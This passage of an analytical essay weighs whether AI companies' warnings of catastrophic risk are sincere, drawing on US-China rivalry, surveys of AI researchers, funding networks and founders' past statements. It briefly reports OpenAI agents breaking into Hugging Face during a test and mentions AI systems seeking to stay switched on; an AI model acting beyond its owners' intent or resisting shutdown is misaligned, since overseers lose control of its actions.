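An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each was close to one of the two sides.

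DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of copied answers would have been less than 0.1% of the total. Even so small a share can have a large effect if it is used late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or to use tools. The Shanghai researchers needed only 10,750 examples. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. DeepSeek could do that, but outsiders would have to trust its report.

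Kratsios argued in April that distilled models may not keep up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. That offers a rough test. If distillation is the main reason rivals have kept up, the American lead should grow once companies get better at blocking it. If rivals' engineering matters more, the lead should stay about the same, and American officials will have blamed theft for what was mostly competition.

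### The case that the concern is real

China's progress in AI is easy to measure, unlike the Soviet missile force, because anyone can test a released model. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. China is therefore a real rival, and Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot" looks doubtful, unless he meant the stronger models that American companies have not released.

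The evidence of espionage and military use is also substantial. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, and a jury later convicted him. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 is weaker evidence because outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account.

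These facts support some of the policies in the table better than others. If Chinese companies and spies are copying American models, that is a reason to guard the models' weights, check who is using the service and perhaps restrict chips, but not to drop safety rules, some of which would require that kind of protection. A speaker who cites Chinese theft as a reason for less regulation is citing a real danger, but less regulation would not reduce it.

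### How Chinese officials and researchers speak of the danger

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest and a danger. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking about AI at the World Economic Forum, said that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator. That April Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

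Some Chinese scientists go further. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award and teaches at Tsinghua University, has signed joint statements with Yoshua Bengio warning that humans could lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results. Coxon said on American television in September that he hoped people in China looking at the same problems would come to the same conclusion. Some already had, and they held no Anthropic shares that could have given them a financial motive.

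Chinese officials have their own reasons to warn about AI. For the Communist Party, AI safety includes preventing AI from spreading forbidden opinions. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, links Chinese AI security to social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance. Warnings also help Chinese diplomats criticise American policy. At the United Nations in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun discussed the risks of AI and accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others, obviously referring to American restrictions. A country slightly behind in AI also has something to gain if everybody slows down.

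The Chinese government has relaxed some rules for its own companies. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri interprets this as a milder form of the American argument, in which fear of falling behind weakens rules that would slow domestic companies. American politicians who say that China will never regulate AI are therefore wrong, though China's strictest rules mainly concern what models may output.

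### The talks of September and November 2026

Despite their rivalry, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI safeguards twice that autumn. At the September summit in Washington, they agreed to begin a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Two days later, Trump told reporters that he would not cooperate with China on AI. He may have seen no contradiction, because rivals can warn each other about accidents without sharing technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. But he was also speaking to American voters, who might see an agreement with Beijing as weakness.

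Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, just after Washington had announced further limits on chip sales to China. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without giving details, and the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this promise.

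The talks are some evidence that both governments take the danger seriously, because neither needed a dialogue on AI to compete. They are not strong evidence, because each leader could use the meetings to present himself at home as responsible without giving anything up. A written agreement that let each side inspect the other's largest data centres would be much stronger evidence, but neither government has announced one.

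## Researchers, campaigners and sceptics outside the companies that warn

Many people who warn about AI would gain nothing from a higher Anthropic share price. Alexander considers this the clearest reason to reject the cynical explanations, and argues that experts without company ties are just as worried as those with them. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns predated OpenAI and Anthropic by decades. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca.

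The warnings about AI did not start with the companies, which counts against the idea that company profits are their main source. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should "expect the machines to take control" at some stage. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall telling Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger (*Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*). A company can still exploit a warning that somebody else made first, so this history doesn't rule out a profit motive. If profits were the main source, we would also expect company employees to be more worried than other researchers, and surveys give some idea of whether they are.

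### What published AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 her team emailed people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. The team had 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The invitation offered $50 and did not mention risk.

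*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers to four questions about the worst outcomes. Each respondent was meant to be asked the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of machines that outdo people at every task being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
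| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans could not control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In the 2023 survey published as "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", between 37.8% and 51.4% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

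The last row of the table shows how much the wording of a question affects the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet people asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116.

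In a related study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

AI researchers are also not expert forecasters, as Grace's team points out. In 2023 those surveyed expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and it took less than three. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how large the danger is, but much better evidence that belief in the danger is common among people who build AI, including many who are not paid by any company.

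### Who answered, and who didn't

One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried may not have opened the survey. Suppose that 45% of respondents, about 1,250 people, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, the true share among all those it reached would be 7%.

Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience who answered nearly the same question before an event about extinction risk from AI. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend such an event are not typical, but AI had also improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys, which may also explain some of the difference.

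AI Impacts replies that about 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left in disgust when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5% as everyone else, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure.

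This reply answers the charge of bias well, but it also makes the 5% less impressive. Someone who has hardly thought about a question is guessing, and 5% is a natural guess for something that seems unlikely but hard to rule out. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or perhaps only people who are already worried bother to learn them.

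A University College London survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked researchers to write down what worried them most about AI, and only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

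The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers, because "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. All five together would come to at most 12%, which is still a small minority.

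Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and asks researchers for predictions they have no special ability to make. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar complaint about the wording. AI Impacts answers that the London survey had a 4% response rate. The London team reports 7.6%, but that figure includes people who only started the survey. The responses it analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

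### Newer surveys, and answers by employer

Grace's team repeated its survey in 2024. According to Alexander, more than half of the 1,580 respondents, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents had said that slower progress would make them more optimistic, and 38% had preferred faster progress. Support for slowing down has probably grown, though the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

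Neither of the two large surveys suggests that companies are the source of worry about AI. AI Impacts found that respondents in industry and in universities both gave median probabilities of at least 5%, though this comparison is coarse because one group's median could be 5% and the other's 10%. The London survey found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%).

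These answers are useful because they were anonymous, so nobody could raise a share price by giving them. They show that researchers who work for companies are not generally more alarmed than those who don't. But most industry researchers do not work at Anthropic or OpenAI, and few have any say in what a chief executive publishes, so the surveys cannot show what the leaders of three or four companies believe.

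### Hinton and Bengio

Among outsiders, defenders of the warnings most often cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10% to 20%, Bengio's as 20% and Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%. The three shared a Turing Award for the same line of research, so knowing how the technology works evidently doesn't lead experts to agree on the risk.

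Alexander is wrong about Hinton when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 for $44 million, and he worked at Google part-time for ten years. He left in May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the danger of AI and that Google had behaved responsibly. He had also invested in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. These ties gave him reasons to speak well of AI, and he gave up a prestigious post to warn about it, though at 75 he had little need of another salary.

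Bengio stayed at his university in Montreal, but he also advised Microsoft and co-founded Element AI, which sold AI services to companies until the software firm ServiceNow bought it in 2020. In 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI that is safe because it has no goals of its own. It began with about $30 million from donors, several of whom also fund other work on existential risk. Bengio therefore benefits if people believe in the danger, since LawZero exists to reduce it. But he announced his change of mind two years before starting LawZero, when he was already among the most cited scientists alive.

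Other people Alexander counts as independent are harder to classify. He cites Paul Christiano as someone who left OpenAI to work on alignment elsewhere, but Christiano had joined OpenAI's board a month before Alexander's essay appeared, in the week Coxon resigned. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in the same week Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

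### Who pays the outsiders

Much of the money for research and campaigning on existential risk comes from a few rich donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers and have increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

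The donors are not strangers to the companies:

- In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation.
- Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and now works at Anthropic himself.
- Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025.
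- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

At Anthropic's November 2026 valuation, every 0.1% of the company is worth $1.5 billion. A donor who holds such a stake for charity can't spend it on themselves, but could pay for a great deal of safety research. So some groups outside the companies depend on money that grows with Anthropic's value.

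The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and still signed the November declaration against Anthropic, so the funding doesn't mean that the groups serve the company. A grant is more likely to influence which dangers people study. If a foundation worries about extinction, applicants have a reason to describe their work as preventing it, and the foundation will tend to choose people who already share its view. An organisation founded to prevent a catastrophe would also find it hard to announce that the catastrophe was unlikely, because its staff would lose their jobs.

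Open Philanthropy did sometimes pay for disagreement. In 2023 it held an essay contest on AI risk and gave both first prizes to essays arguing against common reasons for alarm. It also supported Karger's research group, which ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts on AI put it at 3%. But the superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. They gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

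Some campaigners have more direct interests. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing. In 2024 his center sponsored SB 1047, which would have required such testing. He removed the conflict by giving up his stake in Gray Swan, but only after critics pointed it out. He has since asked for more than the testing his critics thought he could profit from. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that in November Hendrycks called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Someone could make that objection to the remedy while fully accepting the danger.

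Some people who warn about AI have books to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning for about twenty years, mostly to a small audience, so the book can't explain why he started. It may make it harder for him to stop, because after publishing a book with that title he couldn't easily lower his public estimate of the risk to, say, 10%.

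### The network of advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay more than a dozen AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows with technical knowledge in government. Critics told Politico that the fellows shifted attention from present harms to speculative ones, and to licensing rules that would help OpenAI and Anthropic, where the donors had connections. Politico later added that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

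Horizon replied that it chose its fellows itself, promoted no particular policy and did not require fellows to worry about extinction. Supporters pointed out that Congress lacks technical staff and that outside groups have long paid for fellows. Politico found in December 2023 that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia supported a different fellowship programme that placed AI experts in Senate offices.

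Both programmes deserve the same suspicion. A fellow can influence a senator without being instructed to, because a busy office will rely on whoever understands the subject, and the fellow's training will affect which dangers seem important. Politico established who paid and where the fellows worked, but not that any fellow had given dishonest advice.

The network got little for its money, despite Politico's headline that it "took over Washington". Congress passed no licensing law. Biden's order required developers to report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Super PAC spending in 2026 was far larger than spending on any fellowship programme.

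### What people gain by playing the danger down

Investors and chipmakers who dismiss the danger have at least as much money at stake as the companies that warn. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's sales and delay venture capitalists' returns. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that year he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. In 2018, Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped".

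These remarks count against the theory that warnings are generally good for business. Microsoft and Amazon sell AI too, so if frightening people were profitable, their leaders missed a chance to profit. But the remarks are no better evidence about the danger than Amodei's, because each man said what suited his company, though he may also have believed it.

Yann LeCun has kept the same opinion while his financial interests have changed. He used to work at Meta, which opposed strict rules. He now runs his own AI company, which Alexander says is worth $3 billion. It develops systems that learn how the physical world works, because LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He therefore gains if investors decide that OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods can't get there, which would also make those methods unlikely to kill anyone. But he was already saying this at Meta,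 while the company was spending heavily on language models. It would be inconsistent to excuse Amodei because his worries predate Anthropic but not LeCun, whose view predates his own company.

Critics who call AI overrated can also build careers on saying so. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. Gary Marcus has a newsletter whose readers expect him to find fault with language models. Each impressive new model is awkward for these writers, much as each year without disaster is awkward for Yudkowsky. They don't all dismiss danger, though, and Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

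Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes popular books about technology, argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that the attack on Hugging Face points to "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Yet he writes that the more he talks to sources connected to the AI companies, the more he thinks that sincere commitment to futurist ideas drives the companies' irresponsible behaviour. This concession is especially informative because a sceptic like Newport has every reason to call their talk of superintelligence a sales pitch.

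### Corporate power as the larger danger

Researchers who study the present harms of AI often think that both the companies and the campaigners are wrong about where the danger lies. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the open letter calling for a pause by arguing that harm comes from the people and corporations that build and use AI. Gebru had lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

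Their argument starts with the people who choose to sell and use AI. When a welfare office's software wrongly cuts off a family's payments, the office chose to use that software and a company chose to sell it. Saying that "AI" might harm people attributes these choices to a machine and leaves nobody to blame. A handful of companies also own the chips, data and money that AI requires. If governments respond to talk of extinction by trusting a few careful developers with the technology, those companies become even more powerful. On this view, the safeguards can increase the real danger even when the people who propose them are sincere.

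An essay in the magazine Noema extends this argument to politics. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes its conclusion that the future of AI belongs to the public, and not to "those who warn most loudly of gods or monsters". *AI Risks* (2023), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, objects on moral grounds to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. It argues that, taken to extremes, this view would justify sacrificing people alive today to prevent an extinction that may never be a threat.

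Many AI researchers share part of this concern. Two-thirds of respondents to the London survey said that people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects, and a majority thought the industry had too much influence over research priorities.

The disagreement depends on whether an AI system could act effectively against its owner's wishes. If it couldn't, all the danger comes from the owner, and it makes sense to worry about antitrust, labour and privacy law. If it could, moving AI from Anthropic to a public agency would not remove the danger, because the agency couldn't control it either. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that systems can do things their owners didn't intend, though a critic can fairly answer that OpenAI chose to run the test.

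These critics have interests too. They compete with existential-risk researchers for grants and officials' attention, and many depend on foundations that care about civil rights and inequality. But they have no obvious reason to help AI companies, and some have suffered for opposing them. They also want several of the same rules as people who fear extinction, such as outside audits and legal liability for developers.

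### What agreement adds

People with very different things to gain are concerned about AI. Besides researchers, they include Lina Khan, who fought large technology companies as head of the US Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, and that a sizeable minority fear people will lose control of them. No single financial motive fits all these people, so company profits are very unlikely to explain the warnings as a whole, although they may explain the wording or timing of some.

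Agreement is weaker evidence that the warnings are true, because the people who agree may be relying on the same source. If ten neighbours say a roof is unsafe because they all read the same surveyor's report, they are about as convincing as the surveyor. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each of them had climbed up to look.

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much such overlap matters in a 1985 paper on dependent sources of information. Suppose that *n* experts are equally accurate and that any two of them have errors with a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then worth as much as the average of

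*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are worth 4.8 independent ones. A thousand are worth just under 5, and no number of experts will ever be worth more than that.

Nobody has measured how correlated the views of people who warn about AI are, but the correlation is surely well above zero. Many of them learned the argument from the same few authors, attend the same conferences and apply to the same funders. Krueger teaches at the same university as Bengio. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote one of the field's founding papers in 2016. A long list of people who warn is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. The same is true of a long list of people who call the danger science fiction, because sceptics have their own circles too.

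Another signature on an open letter therefore adds little compared with a person who reached the conclusion by a different route. Hinton is probably the best example of such a person. He had long assumed that AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. By his own account, he changed his mind in early 2023 while comparing computers with brains. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it all by copying their weights, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly. He concluded from his own research on how brains learn that digital intelligence might be better than ours, though he may be wrong.

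## Whether companies say the same thing over time and to different audiences

The leaders of AI companies are not independent sources on the danger of AI, but they have talked about it for more than a decade to bloggers, senators and investors, and that record can be used to test their sincerity. Leaders who held a belief before there was money in it, and who repeat it when doing so brings them no benefit, probably mean it, while those whose claims change with the audience are more likely to be choosing them for effect.

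The test can mislead, though, because sensible people change their minds when the evidence changes and can honestly stress different things to different listeners. A surgeon might discuss an operation's death rate with colleagues but tell a nervous patient that most people recover well. Such differences become suspicious if the statements can't both be true, or if every change suits the speaker.

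### What the founders said before they had AI companies to sell

Alexander argues that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. For Amodei, he cites a conversation from October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no job in technology. Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, met Eliezer Yudkowsky to discuss the strategy of his non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements.

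The summary doesn't support Alexander's phrase, because Amodei was one of the sceptics. Yudkowsky described an AI meant to make people happy that instead maximises the number of smiling faces and fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) released with the summary, Amodei doubts that an AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because nobody could tell exactly what some of its parts were doing. But he answered "Right, clearly" when Yudkowsky said that an error in how a system modifies itself could twist its later purpose.

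In 2013 Amodei took the subject seriously when he could not profit from it, but he was much less worried than he is now. His statements from 2017, when he was a researcher at OpenAI, suggest a better explanation for the change than his growing shareholding. The programmer Jeff Kaufman interviewed him that July and published notes in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017). Amodei told him that researchers would probably learn how to give advanced AI the right goals if it took a long time to arrive. He thought the risk would be much higher if advanced AI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling, meaning bigger models and more computing power. Scaling then worked extremely well, so anyone who held that view in 2017 should have become more worried over the next few years, whatever shares they owned.

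The same month, Amodei said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. Such cooperation is the core of the second step in his 2026 pacing proposal. Anthropic did not exist in 2017, so he can't have come up with the idea to protect its lead. He did have a modest professional stake in people taking the danger seriously, since he and Paul Christiano were then OpenAI's entire safety team.

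Sam Altman's early warning was more closely tied to his business plans. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A second post called for regulation and thanked Amodei especially for commenting on drafts, so the two men's warnings weren't independent. That May, Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". This led to OpenAI, and Musk became its main early donor largely because he feared what Google might build. Fear of AI therefore did help to raise money in 2015, but Musk already had that fear when Altman approached him.

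Elon Musk was warning about AI before he had an AI company of his own. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to "summoning the demon". In January 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research. He had also invested in DeepMind, partly, he said, to keep an eye on it. His warnings have changed little since then, but he has not always acted in line with them. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and in the same month he registered xAI, which set out to train the kind of model the letter covered.

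DeepMind's founders were also talking about the danger before Google bought their company in January 2014. Answering questions on the web forum LessWrong in 2011, Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that nobody had a good estimate. He had a start-up to finance, and at least one of its investors, Jaan Tallinn, shared his worry, so the remark was not completely disinterested. But it was an unguarded answer on a small forum, and someone making a sales pitch would probably not have admitted to so much uncertainty.

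Demis Hassabis left less of a public record from those years. The best evidence is that DeepMind reportedly made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google. That condition could have put off a buyer, but Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders can't tell whether the board restrained anyone.

These records show that company leaders did not invent the danger once they had shares to sell. They provide much less evidence about the remedies the leaders now propose, most of which are recent.

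### Changes in tone and in promises

Altman's tone softened between 2023 and 2025. In January 2023 he said at an investors' event that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us", and in May he signed the statement on extinction. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had started and was so far much less weird than one might expect. He still listed alignment as a problem to solve, but the essay was mostly about abundance.

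He may have learned from experience, since by 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. He may also have been adjusting to a new government, whose vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities and not its safety. OpenAI was also raising $40 billion and trying to remove the cap on what its investors could earn.

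If new evidence had changed Altman's mind, he should have sounded calmer everywhere. But in July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference that people losing control of AI was one of three kinds of danger that scared him. He seems to have kept the belief but become more selective about where he mentioned it, which fits the political and financial explanations better. However, his softer tone weakens the theory that warnings are good for business, because he adopted it during one of the largest private fundraising rounds in history. By September 2026, when he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, alarm about AI was popular again. He also had a new reason for alarm, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

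Anthropic weakened its promises as its warnings grew louder. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan to strengthen safeguards as models became more capable and to pause if the safeguards fell behind. According to a critic cited in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, employees said the policy "binds them to a mast". But the promise to pause was only implicit, and from the start Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, which grades how developers manage risk, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while its rivals carried on.

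*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accuses Anthropic of making such changes without openly admitting them and concludes that the company's real mission is commercial. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* describes a similar shift, from cautious research inside the company to products for Amazon and the military.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that every step came at a higher valuation, but the valuation rose throughout the period, so any change would have. It is more telling that all the changes it lists made the promises easier to keep. A sincere company under pressure from rivals might make such changes, but so might one that wanted a reputation for caution without the expense of being cautious.

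### What they say in private

People have less reason to perform in an email or a diary than in a speech. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its founders of betraying the non-profit he had funded, and the case made years of their private writing public.

Much of the correspondence concerns the dangers of AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later, he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new laboratory. Altman had a reason to please Musk even in these emails, because Musk was rich and known to be frightened of AI.

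A September 2017 email is harder to explain as flattery. Musk was demanding control of a proposed for-profit version of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their largest donor by sending the email, and Musk did leave a few months later.

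Brockman also wrote about money in his diary, which he presumably never expected anyone else to read. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in 2017. That autumn he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Alexander quotes a similar story from the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented executives with a plan to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

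The founders were evidently afraid of AGI, and especially of somebody else controlling it. That kind of fear combines easily with ambition, because it makes winning look like a duty. But this is a biased sample of what they wrote, because Musk's lawyers looked for evidence of greed, OpenAI's looked for evidence that Musk wanted control, and neither side had a reason to publicise a routine memo about safety.

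The lawsuit also bears on how far to trust Altman's word. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", and he returned within days. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition about a memo in which he had told directors that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". An outside law firm concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Still, people who worked closely with him accused him of telling different colleagues different things, so his statements, whether alarming or reassuring, are not good evidence of what he thinks.

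Accounts of private talk at Anthropic conflict. Jacob Coxon claims that AI executives sound more afraid in private than in public. If he is right, the public warnings understate what the executives believe, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory claims. But he worked at Anthropic only briefly, and nobody has published a recording. In a passage that Willison quotes, the reporter Kevin Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" when he visited the company in 2023. Roose compared himself to a food writer whose hosts in the kitchen would talk only about food poisoning. But the staff were talking to a reporter, so his account doesn't show what they say in private.

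*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* makes almost the opposite accusation. It says that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public, but that in meetings with officials the company talks about the risk from smarter-than-human AI much as OpenAI's lobbyists do. Samin offers no evidence beyond inviting readers to ask. In an open Senate hearing in July 2023, Amodei did mention existential risk, though he spent far more time on biological weapons. Coxon and Samin could both be right, since someone can be frightened in private and still speak cautiously to officials. Officials who attended the meetings could confirm or refute Samin's claim.

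### What Anthropic told investors

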